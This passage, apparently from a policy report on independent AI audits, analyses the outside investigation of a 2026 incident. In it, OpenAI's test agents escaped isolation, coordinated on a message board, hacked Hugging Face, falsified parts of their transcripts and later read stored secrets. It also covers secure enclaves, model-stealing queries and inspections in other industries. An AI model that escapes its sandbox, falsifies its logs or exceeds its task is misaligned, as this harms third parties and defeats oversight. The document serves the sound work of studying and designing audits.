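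Cotra also doubts that "verification" is the right goal yet. Companies' claims about losing control of AI are often too vague to confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. Readers would learn little from an evaluator's approval of such a claim. Cotra would rather evaluators investigate the underlying questions and publish what they find, as scientists do.

Full publication could increase the risk that METR was assessing, though. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up AI research, details of how Anthropic does this could help competitors do the same. Cotra accepts that evaluators will have to work around some redactions made to protect intellectual property. A second evaluator, chosen by someone other than the company or METR, could read the same withheld evidence and publish a separate judgment. If the two evaluators disagreed, readers would learn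 that the evidence was ambiguous without having to see it. The second evaluator could also say whether each redaction was justified, as Anthropic asked METR to do in 2025.

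## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit software flaws, on an unreleased research model and on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but many found each other on an improvised message board and got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI connected the break-in to its agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

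OpenAI then asked METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, to examine the agents' behaviour. It did so voluntarily, since the incident did not trigger the reporting duties in California's SB 53, according to Goyal and colleagues. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report. Readers can therefore compare what the outside investigators established from partial records with what the company says it knew.

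### The terms

According to Goyal and colleagues, the investigation was limited to three researchers, six days at OpenAI's offices, and seven questions agreed beforehand. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. Charnock and colleagues add that the investigators had no direct access to infrastructure data. METR's report confirms all of this, but its details make some of the restrictions look milder.

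The investigation was originally planned for two days, and OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. They couldn't query the research model, but OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using it too. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could request data, and OpenAI supplied more several times. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

The questions were narrower. They covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and why, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed, a question OpenAI had requested. None covered what OpenAI's staff had known or done. The parties agreed to leave out how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good OpenAI's own investigation was.

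The investigation was also restricted to certain dates. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. METR says that OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but that almost all the transcripts METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later.

OpenAI could redact anything non-public except the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed the investigators to publish 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, while their private report had over 100. They paraphrased many of the others. They left out one extract, in which an agent seemed unsure whether a trick would work, because it wasn't among the 30 and they didn't understand it well enough to paraphrase. A limit like this tends to remove ambiguous evidence, which readers would benefit most from seeing verbatim.

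METR states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond the redactions noted in the report. One of these concerns how the research model was trained and used. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected its judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted access like that of the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes. The criticism is fair about the questions and the right to redact, but less fair about the data, because OpenAI eventually shared far more than it first offered.

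### How questions about the data produced more data

The investigators began with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million entries, which arrived late on the last day of the first visit. Most entries were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files.

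In the first draft, the investigators said they couldn't draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how OpenAI had put the data together or how complete it was. On 3 August they proposed broader datasets to OpenAI. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing ones and let the investigators describe the gap in the report, since reconstructing the rest would take substantial time.

On the second visit, the investigators learned that OpenAI had found the roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that helped in other ways. To measure how much the search had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and they could trace only three of those to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI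 repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

OpenAI then collected 1,196 transcripts with a much simpler search for ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. Some were already in the earlier set, so the total came to about 1,300. When the investigators repeated their check, they found the exact action behind 93 of 100 sampled messages and the likely author of six more. METR concludes that it had a bit over 90% of the board's activity, though with such a small sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. Much of the missing activity seems to have disappeared when agents' workspaces reset or transcripts ended early, which is less worrying than if OpenAI had chosen what to leave out.

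The investigators could make this check because the message board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. With the transcripts alone, they would have had no good way to tell that most of the activity was missing.

The extra data changed the findings considerably. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been, and they had taken "PHASEONE" for a stage in a joint project. On the third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They also found that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, its report would have contained neither finding.

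### What the records supported

The best-supported findings are about the number and type of agents. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved were copies of the research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from nearly complete records, although AI classifiers did much of the counting.

The records also show that agents often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to.

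The agents' motives are less certain. Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. These agents had worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR had an AI system sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system classified about 60% as mainly wanting to understand or reach the scorer, and about 30% as mainly wanting solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate.

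The investigators had to rely on AI because many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Over six days they used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages and made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

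The analysts were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR says it can't rule out that the analysts lied.

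This matters most for the finding that agents rarely tried to avoid detection by humans, because a lenient or dishonest analyst would have reported the same thing. Repeating the search with another developer's model would have been a useful check. OpenAI might have refused to send its transcripts to a competitor, but it could have downloaded an open-weight model and run it on its own machines.

### What the limits left open

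Without access to the research model, the investigators could describe what the agents did but couldn't test why. For example, they couldn't rerun the agents with solvable tasks or without a message board. They also couldn't test whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, though that was outside the agreed questions.

They also couldn't study how the behaviour had developed, because the agreed terms didn't let them search the training data for similar behaviour or remove parts of the data to see what changed. METR had said in July that investigators of such incidents should be able to do such searches, and that removing data would help further, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

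The end date of 13 July was reasonable for the attack on Hugging Face, which had cut off the agents' access that day. But it also weakened the evidence about the attack. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator control of the computers that hosted the message board, so they could have changed or deleted messages before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thinks this is unlikely, but it had no transcripts from 19 July to check.

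The start date posed a similar problem. The investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the system that hosted an earlier message board. OpenAI told them the replacement had erased the old messages. Yet OpenAI's report says staff preserved the old system's storage on 5 July, and it quotes a message from 12 May. At least some of the earlier messages evidently survived, in that storage or in other records. The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they may not have known there was anything to ask for.

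### OpenAI's account

Fortune counted 37 pages in OpenAI's report and 91 in the investigators'. OpenAI's shorter report covers a longer period and contains much more information about the company.

| Subject | METR's report | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| Events before July | One transcript, from 26 June | First message-board post on 12 May; an internal team saw such activity in late May; security alert on 27 June |
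| Number of agents | About 1,200 on the board, about 700 in the attack | Not given |
| Damage to Hugging Face | Outside the agreed questions | Agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories |
| How the agents cooperated | Detailed history of joint projects, assignments and disputes | Brief description |
| Events after 13 July | Outside the agreed dates | On 19 July, agents took control of a research cluster at OpenAI and read 956 stored secrets |
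| Origins in training | Outside the agreed questions | Probing of off-limits infrastructure became more common during a training run |
| Missing evidence | Estimated | Not estimated |

OpenAI itself disclosed the most damaging facts about its conduct, and it deserves some credit for doing so. When the alert came on 27 June, staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using a message board and advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios reported this under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The outside investigation covered 27 June, but the investigators didn't report the decision because their questions didn't cover the company's response. Nobody independent has established who knew about the alert or how they interpreted it.

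The two reports also differ on points that both cover. METR says an agent found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI says 14. On motive, OpenAI's technical report describes an attempt to steal solutions, but METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer. OpenAI's shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), is closer to METR's view. It calls the search for solutions a primary motive, but adds that many agents kept attacking Hugging Face after they had the right answer because they wrongly believed the scorer would make a particular check.

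The disagreement about falsified records is more serious. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had falsified the record of a command or its output. All the cases it saw were small tests. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both statements could be true if those logs are separate from the transcripts METR received, but neither report says whether they are. OpenAI received METR's draft a week before publication, so it had a chance to explain the difference. An investigator with direct access to the logging system could probably have settled the question by comparing the logs with the transcripts.

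OpenAI also makes claims about its safeguards that the investigators had no mandate to check. It reports that the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than 100-fold. It doesn't say which model it tested, and the result may not come from the research model, which it had stopped running by 25 July.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But OpenAI has expanded that monitoring since the incident, and an attack is easier to catch when its details are already known. A better test would be to have outsiders stage attacks the monitoring team hasn't seen, as a METR employee did at Anthropic in March.

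## Secure computing that lets evaluators work remotely

The investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to travel to OpenAI's offices and work on data that OpenAI had selected. But much of an audit consists of running programs on models and records, and a developer can let evaluators do that remotely without handing over the models or records.

### Research interfaces and flexible query interfaces

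The simplest arrangement is a research interface. The model stays on the developer's servers, and the evaluator sends commands from a fixed menu. One command might fine-tune the model on 20 examples and return its new score, while another might return the activations for a given prompt. In the chemistry test, the evaluator could check, without holding the weights, whether fine-tuning on a few correct answers makes the score jump. But an evaluator with a new method has to wait for the developer to add it to the menu.

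A flexible query interface lets evaluators write their own programs. The developer supplies a mock model, which accepts the same commands as the real one but has meaningless weights, and mock data with the same layout but invented contents. The evaluator gets the program working on these and submits it, and the developer's system runs it on the real model and data. Casper and colleagues proposed this design in 2024. Evaluators can use the mocks to find programming errors, but not to judge whether a test is any good. For example, they can't work out how strongly to fine-tune the real model by practising on random weights. A serious test will therefore probably need several rounds of submission.

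Both designs protect the developer better than the evaluator, because the developer still controls the machine. The developer can read every question, and questions that end up in a training set are useless for later tests. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models. The developer can also return false results, as a simulated developer did in Goyal and colleagues' experiments. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods do a poor job of protecting both sides' secrets, and that evaluators' secrets get the least protection.

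### How an interface can leak the model's design

The developer isn't completely safe either, because ordinary outputs can reveal facts about the model's design. Suppose the last step of a tiny model turns three internal numbers, *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, into scores for eight words. Each word has three fixed weights, and its score is

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + *w*₃*h*₃

The evaluator sees only the scores. Four prompts give these lists:

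| Prompt | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Word 5 | Word 6 | Word 7 | Word 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | −1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 2 |

List D equals A + 2B − C. For word 5, for example, 2 + 2×4 − 1 = 9. The evaluator can work out the multipliers 1, 2 and −1 from the first three words, and the same multipliers give the right scores for the other five. This match would be an unlikely coincidence if there were four or more internal numbers. Two would be too few, because no mixture of A and B gives C. The evaluator concludes that the internal size is three, and can confirm it with a fifth prompt. Log-probabilities, which many interfaces return, work almost as well, since they differ from the raw scores only by a constant subtracted from each list.

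Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, did this to commercial models. They found the internal sizes of two of OpenAI's older models, Ada (1,024) and Babbage (2,048), and recovered each model's final layer of weights (up to a change of coordinates) for under $20 in queries. They also found the internal size of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its final layer would cost less than $2,000. The interface showed only the few most likely words, but it let customers raise the scores of words they chose, so the researchers could make the other words appear a few at a time. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make the attack harder.

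Recovering the final layer is far from stealing the model, because that layer is a small part of a large model. But a research interface reveals more than a commercial one. If it returns raw activations, the evaluator can learn the model's internal size by counting the numbers in them. The developer can reduce the leak by running the evaluator's analysis on its own servers and returning only the result, such as a probe's suspicion score for each answer. The evaluator then has to trust that the analysis ran as written.

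### How an enclave shows which code it ran

A secure enclave is meant to remove most of that need for trust. The processor encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory with a key it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops, so the machine's owner can't read the contents. NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics processor with this feature, which matters for audits because large models run far too slowly on ordinary processors.

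Remote users need attestation as well as encryption, because encryption doesn't show them what the software inside the enclave will do with their data. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate confirming that the key is genuine. As the enclave starts, the machine computes a fingerprint (a hash) of each layer of software before running it, and any change to the software changes the fingerprint. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprints and a random number that the user has just supplied, so nobody can pass off an old report as new. The user compares the fingerprints with those of software they trust, ideally software they have built from public source code, and sends their data only if everything matches.

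A valid attestation therefore shows that particular software is running on a genuine chip, but not that the software is free of flaws. The user also has to trust the manufacturer, since outsiders can't inspect the chip's lowest-level code. According to Trask, Messing and colleagues, the cloud company and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to defeat the scheme.

### The test by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

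In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. As described by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, the test went as follows:

1. Anthropic supplied the model and the institute supplied the test questions. Each kept its material on its own server, which ran OpenMined's PySyft software, and offered a mock version for inspection.
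2. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock versions. With the code came a set of policies on which material it could use, how it would run, and what it would output.
3. Both organisations read the code and policies and signed their approval. They could check the enclave's attestation through services run by Microsoft and NVIDIA.
4. The two servers sent the real model and questions over encrypted channels to an H100 enclave on Microsoft's cloud.
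5. The enclave ran the code, released the result to the researcher who had started the job, deleted what was left and shut down.

With this design, Anthropic doesn't see the questions, the institute doesn't see the weights, and Microsoft sees neither. However, the institute could see the model's architecture because the software couldn't yet hide it.

Both organisations approved the output in advance, when they approved the code and its policies, so they had to judge from the code what a result might reveal. Research data centres, by contrast, often have staff check the actual results before release. An enclave does not prevent the leak in the score-list example, because it will return full score lists if both sides approve a program that outputs them.

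The test used GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019, and five questions from a public biology dataset called CAMEL-bio. Neither side risked exposing secrets, so the test couldn't show whether a company's security team would allow the same setup with a valuable model.

The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving data, running the code and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and agreeing on the code took the rest. Participants also found that the process exposed them to a lot of technical detail, and they wanted something like the padlock that browsers show for a secure website. Charnock and colleagues also note the inconvenience of needing all parties online at the same time.

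### A larger trial with a Gemini model

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial in which both sides had real secrets to protect. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests of a Gemini Flash-Lite model in an enclave on Google's cloud, again using PySyft. AVERI, the auditing research institute where Brundage works, used prompts from MLCommons, a consortium that produces AI benchmarks. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed and covered chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, among other subjects. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts on harmful content in a Singaporean context.

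AVERI's staff decrypted the model's answers and scored them. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* adds that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the answers. The technical report by Trask, Messing and colleagues shows that the arrangement worked but doesn't give the model's scores. Most of its authors work for Google or OpenMined, both of which have a technology to promote here.

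But they describe several gaps in the protection. Under the intended design, either side can hide part of its code if software confirms that the hidden part uses only approved operations, such as adding two arrays, that can't send data anywhere. Google would have had to rewrite much of Gemini's code to meet this condition and judged that too large a task, so some of its code ran without inspection, with AVERI's knowledge and agreement. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly as Google had built it, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.

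The 2024 trial had a neutral host, but it involved nothing that needed protecting. In the Gemini trial, both AVERI's prompts and Google's model weights needed protecting, and Google owned the data centre. The prompts were probably quite safe from accidents, such as a log being added to a training set by mistake, but protecting them from a developer determined to read them would depend partly on trust in Google. The evaluator could ask to use another company's cloud, but Google would then have to trust a competitor's machines with its weights.

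The model was also small enough to fit on a single H100. It came from Flash-Lite, Google's line of small, cheap models. Trask, Messing and colleagues write that the largest models are growing beyond trillions of parameters and will need many chips working together. The 2024 report warned that the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of the system.

It is also unclear how much an enclave would slow down a large model. Both reports put the slowdown at under 5%. But *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes a benchmark of H100 enclaves in which encrypted transfers between the CPU and GPU were the main bottleneck, so tests that move a lot of data in and out of the GPU will probably slow down by more than 5%.

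In both trials, the evaluator received only answers to prompts. In the chemistry test, this level of access would keep the questions secret but would not rule out any of the five explanations for the model's failure. An enclave could also run fine-tuning or read activations if both sides approved the code, which seems a more useful next step for audits than a bigger benchmark.

### How enclaves fail

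Researchers have broken the chips' protection. SecurityWeek reports that a team from Purdue University and Georgia Tech extracted keys from Intel and AMD enclaves of the types used in the two trials, using a device placed between a computer's processor and its memory. An attacker with stolen attestation keys can run an AI model without protection while the attestation still appears valid. The attack, called TEE.fail, requires physical access to the machine, which rules out most hackers but not the company that runs the data centre. There is no sign that anyone has used it against an evaluator, but it weakens the case for letting a developer host its own audit.

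More ordinary mistakes have already led to breaches. Several companies now sell access to AI models that run inside enclaves, and *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes recent attacks on two of them. At Phala, the breached server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the enclave's protection. At NEAR AI, the enclave worked, but in early November 2026 an attacker used a flaw in the model-serving software inside it to run malicious code. Outside reviewers had been warning since August that the relevant controls required no password, but they missed the two further weaknesses that the attacker used. Miller also describes a flaw in a third service, Venice, that four volunteer reviews, including Miller's own, had missed.

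An evaluator who checks an attestation therefore relies on someone having read the code carefully. A half-hour approval call is unlikely to reveal flaws like these. Using the same software for many audits would help, because specialists could examine it once and thoroughly.

### Attested benchmarks and zero-knowledge proofs

In the two trials, attestation reassured only the developer and the evaluator. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) uses it to convince regulators and users as well. The auditor loads encrypted test code and questions into an enclave, and the developer loads the encrypted model. The enclave runs the test and produces an overall score, with a signed statement linking it to the fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. The score and statement go into a public log. Later, when a user sends a prompt to the model in another enclave, the answer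 comes with a statement that the same model received that score.

This addresses a long-standing problem with audits, which is that the evaluator may have tested a different version from the one people use. But the link covers only what runs inside the enclave. If the developer adds or removes a filter outside the enclave, the model's fingerprint stays the same even though users get different answers.

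Schnabl and colleagues demonstrated the scheme on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with 500 prompts for each of three benchmarks. Their enclave had no graphics processor, and they had to compress the model to fit it in. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics processor. So an attestation may be valid even though the model tested is noticeably worse than the one the developer offers.

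The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the graphics processor's $0.12. (The paper gives a factor of 21.7, which matches its results for an ordinary processor without an enclave.) The enclave was also about 110 times slower. Most of the overhead comes from the lack of a graphics processor, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that an enclave with one could reduce it to about five times.

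They also suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. A reader who distrusts one manufacturer could then rely on another's attestation. But the weights and questions would be in more places, and one broken enclave would be enough to leak them.

A zero-knowledge proof requires no special chip and no trust in a manufacturer. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing about them but makes any later change detectable. For each answer, the developer then computes a proof that the committed weights produce that answer to the given question. Anyone can check the proof without learning anything else about the weights.

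Zero-knowledge proofs take a great deal of computing. Schnabl and colleagues describe a leading method as orders of magnitude slower than theirs. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024), one of the larger demonstrations, took just under 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, a benchmark with 500 questions would take about five days, and frontier models are many times larger.

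Zero-knowledge proofs also have limits that faster computers won't remove. The developer computes the proof, so in the usual design it has to see the evaluator's questions. A developer could also commit to a safer version of its model and deploy another, unless it supplies proofs with the answers it gives to customers. For now, such proofs seem best suited to narrow claims about small models, or to a few important answers. Charnock and colleagues think that enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could eventually give evaluators access to training data too, but that both must first become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations.

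### Which records these tools can carry

These tools suit contextual information that is already in a file, provided the evaluator knows what to compute from it. The clearest example is training data. In the chemistry test, an evaluator could count how many documents about nerve agents survived the developer's filters and receive only the number. The list of search terms is also sensitive, so an enclave would keep it from the developer. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that involve sensitive data and plans to use the results for voluntary standards.

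Even a count can reveal confidential information. If a search finds 40 documents, and the same search excluding one named document finds 39, the evaluator knows that the document is in the training data. Each request looks harmless by itself, so someone has to review the whole series.

Secure computing also suits internal test results. A program can recompute a developer's published score from the raw transcripts and report whether the two scores match. A similar program with access to the original replies could have caught the miscounted survey response in Anthropic's February risk report without revealing who wrote each reply.

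Logs are harder to examine remotely because investigators often learn what to look for only by reading them, as with the agent called "PHASEONE" in the Hugging Face case. No mock log would have contained that name. An evaluator can still search for known warning signs, and the developer can't prepare for the search if it doesn't know what the signs are. But if each search took as long to agree on as the OpenMined test, 100 searches would need about 47 hours of calls. The developer would have to approve whole classes of searches in advance, or let the evaluator read the logs in person.

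None of these tools can show that a set of records is complete. Attestation can prove that a program ran on a particular file, but not that the file contains everything it should. An enclave would have certified an analysis of OpenAI's first, incomplete set of transcripts just as it would an analysis of the fuller set. Developers could send an outsider a fingerprint of their logs every day. If someone later deleted or changed an entry, the logs would no longer match the fingerprint.

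An AI system could summarise minutes and decision memos in an enclave, in line with Brundage and colleagues' suggestion for sensitive documents. Attestation could then show which system wrote the summary and which files it used. The evaluator would know that nobody at the company had edited the summary, but not whether it left anything out.

Secure enclaves don't work for interviews, meetings or live operations. An interviewer chooses the next question after hearing the last answer, and an employee may mention a problem that no file contains. To find out whether staff respond to an alert at three in the morning, an evaluator has to watch them or stage an alert. An evaluator can interview people by video, but no enclave can limit what the evaluator remembers afterwards.

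## Secured rooms and on-site inspectors in other industries

An auditor who wants to interview staff, watch a team respond to an alert or follow an unexpected lead through internal records usually has to work inside the company. Courts, bank supervisors and nuclear inspectors have had the same need for decades. They examine material its owner would prefer to keep private, under written rules about what they may see and take away.

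### Source code in patent cases

When one company accuses another of infringing a software patent, its experts usually have to read the other company's source code, and the two companies are often competitors. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, has a template for handling this, the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*. Its section on source code is optional, and the two sides can negotiate changes.

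The code stays in a secured room, typically at the offices of the owner's lawyers, on a secured computer that isn't connected to the internet or to other machines. The other side's outside lawyers and approved experts can read and search the code but can't copy it, and that side's in-house lawyers can't inspect it. That side also keeps a record of everyone who has inspected the code. The owner may watch the reviewers, but only to make sure they don't record or transmit code. This limit protects the reviewers, because an owner who noted which files they opened could work out their legal argument.

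Reviewers can ask for printouts of limited portions that they need for court filings or expert reports. They may take these out of the room, but must keep them locked up and never scan them. If the owner objects that they want too much, the reviewers have to persuade the judge.

In most other disputes, the owner bears the burden of proof. Before an expert sees any code, the owner receives the expert's CV and a list of their clients from the past five years, and has 14 days to object. If the dispute reaches a judge, the owner must show that the risk of harm outweighs the other side's need. The order also forbids companies from marking material as secret indiscriminately, and an owner loses a challenged label if they don't defend it in court within 21 days.

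In some cases, the restrictions have tightened over time. In 2006 the same court let one side's lawyers or expert keep an electronic copy of the code and up to three paper copies, according to K&L Gates' *Collaboration Props., Inc. v. Tandberg ASA* (2006). In 2013 a judge refused to let a company suing Apple make electronic copies, according to K&L Gates' *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*. Software Litigation Consulting's *Source Code & Software Patents* complains that the usual requirement to show a specific harm often seems to be ignored when source code is involved. The complaint comes from a consultant to people who litigate over code, but it describes a plausible risk for AI audits too. Each new restriction looks prudent by itself, and nobody measures what reviewers miss because of it.

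### Bank inspections by the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the euro area's largest banks, and its inspectors get much wider access than patent experts. The ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018), which is now being revised, summarises the rules. Within the scope of the inspection, the team can demand any document and take copies. It can also search all relevant computer systems with read-only access. The bank must provide a lockable room near the area under inspection, with workstations, telephones and internet access.

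Since copies can leave the building, the bank's protection comes mainly from the inspectors' legal duty of secrecy, which continues after they leave the job. Inspectors follow the bank's rules on data protection and physical access as far as their work allows. The guide doesn't provide for escorts. A bank may appoint a contact person to arrange meetings, but inspectors can meet any employee without that person present.

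Much of the work is comparing what the bank has written down with what it does. Inspectors check samples of loan files, recalculate the bank's figures, and follow a process from start to finish to see whether the documented steps take place. They can ask the bank to run its risk models under hypothetical market conditions. Staff are also expected to volunteer relevant information, which helps inspectors who don't know what to ask for.

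The bank has two weeks to comment on the draft report. The final version includes its comments and the lead inspector's replies, so readers can see where the two disagree. Inspectors also explain their preliminary findings on site, which lets the bank correct factual errors early, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Vigilanza Bce, ispezioni piu' concise e mirate, tempi calano a 203 giorni*. A similar discussion might have settled some of the factual differences between METR's and OpenAI's reports on the Hugging Face incident. If anyone at a bank obstructs an inspection, the national supervisor must help the inspectors. The ECB can also impose binding measures after giving the bank a hearing.

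These powers don't help much if inspections are rare or slow. *A comparative review of worldwide on-site banking supervision trends* (Santoni, Rapalino and Nesti, 2025) discusses an International Monetary Fund study of 60 assessments of bank supervision. In advanced economies, on-site inspection was the second-largest weakness among supervisory techniques, partly because supervisors had too few staff and inspected too rarely. The ECB's inspections took an average of 33 weeks from the opening meeting to the final report in 2025. *More risk-focused and effective on-site investigations* (Mercier, Ripoll Sánchez and Kostribova, 2026) reports that the average has fallen to 29 weeks, with the on-site phase typically taking 4 to 16 of them. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's original biology filter within about two months, so the report from a 29-week inspection would have described a safeguard that no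 longer existed.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting uranium or plutonium to make them. Its inspectors get the narrowest access of the three groups. Under the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. On routine visits, inspectors see the accounting records and the "strategic points" that the agency and the state have agreed on. They can take their own measurements and, if the agreement provides for it, install cameras and seals. They may not operate equipment or give orders to staff. Routine inspection of a reactor can't exceed one sixth of a person-year annually.

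A state can require nuclear inspectors to examine particularly sensitive design information on the state's premises, so that the documents never leave. This is probably the closest nuclear precedent for the secure room that Casper and colleagues proposed for AI audits in 2024.

The state may send people to accompany the inspectors, as long as they don't delay the work. In the United States, a rule of the nuclear regulator, the NRC, provided for one of its employees to be with the inspectors at all times. A state can also refuse an individual inspector, and the agency then proposes another. If repeated refusals hamper inspections, the matter goes to the agency's Board of Governors. Most other disputes can go to three arbitrators, but the Board can demand urgent action without waiting for them.

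The inspectors' main tool is accounting. For each area of a facility, they compare the amount of material that should be there with the amount they measure:

unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109 kg, 1 kg is unaccounted for. The agency reports that figure with its margin of error, since the difference could come from measurement error or theft. Few AI audits have a comparable way to notice that something is missing.

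The method works only for material the state has declared. The agreements cover all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, as the Congressional Research Service (2017) notes, but routine inspectors went only to declared sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered a covert Iraqi weapons programme that those visits had missed. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which states declare more and give inspectors broader access, partly so that they can look for undeclared activities. The agency had previously lacked the legal authority for some of this. The United States can still exclude activities of direct national security significance from inspection, as *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* explains.

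An AI developer could unintentionally cause the same kind of failure by choosing which systems an evaluator visits. Anthropic's staff found a fourth security incident only because they came across transcripts their first search had missed. A version of the nuclear balance might help. An evaluator could take the total hours a developer's chips were running, subtract the hours accounted for in its job records, and ask about the rest. But this would not reveal chips the developer hadn't listed, including any it rented elsewhere.

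### Inspectors who stay

All three groups of visitors leave when the job is done, but the NRC also keeps resident inspectors at US nuclear power plants, usually two or more at each. Charnock and colleagues cite the federal rule on their access as a precedent for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Plants must give resident inspectors free office space and the same access as regular employees, and plant staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived. Examiners of the largest US banks have also worked for years from offices inside them. An inspector who is there every day doesn't need to negotiate each visit and is more likely to notice when a routine changes.

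On-site inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC should have identified the corrosion. Resident inspectors had known about acid deposits on the lid and clogged air monitors but weren't alarmed, and the NRC had consistently rated the operator a good performer. The inspectors may have trusted the plant too much after years there, or they may not have understood what the deposits meant.

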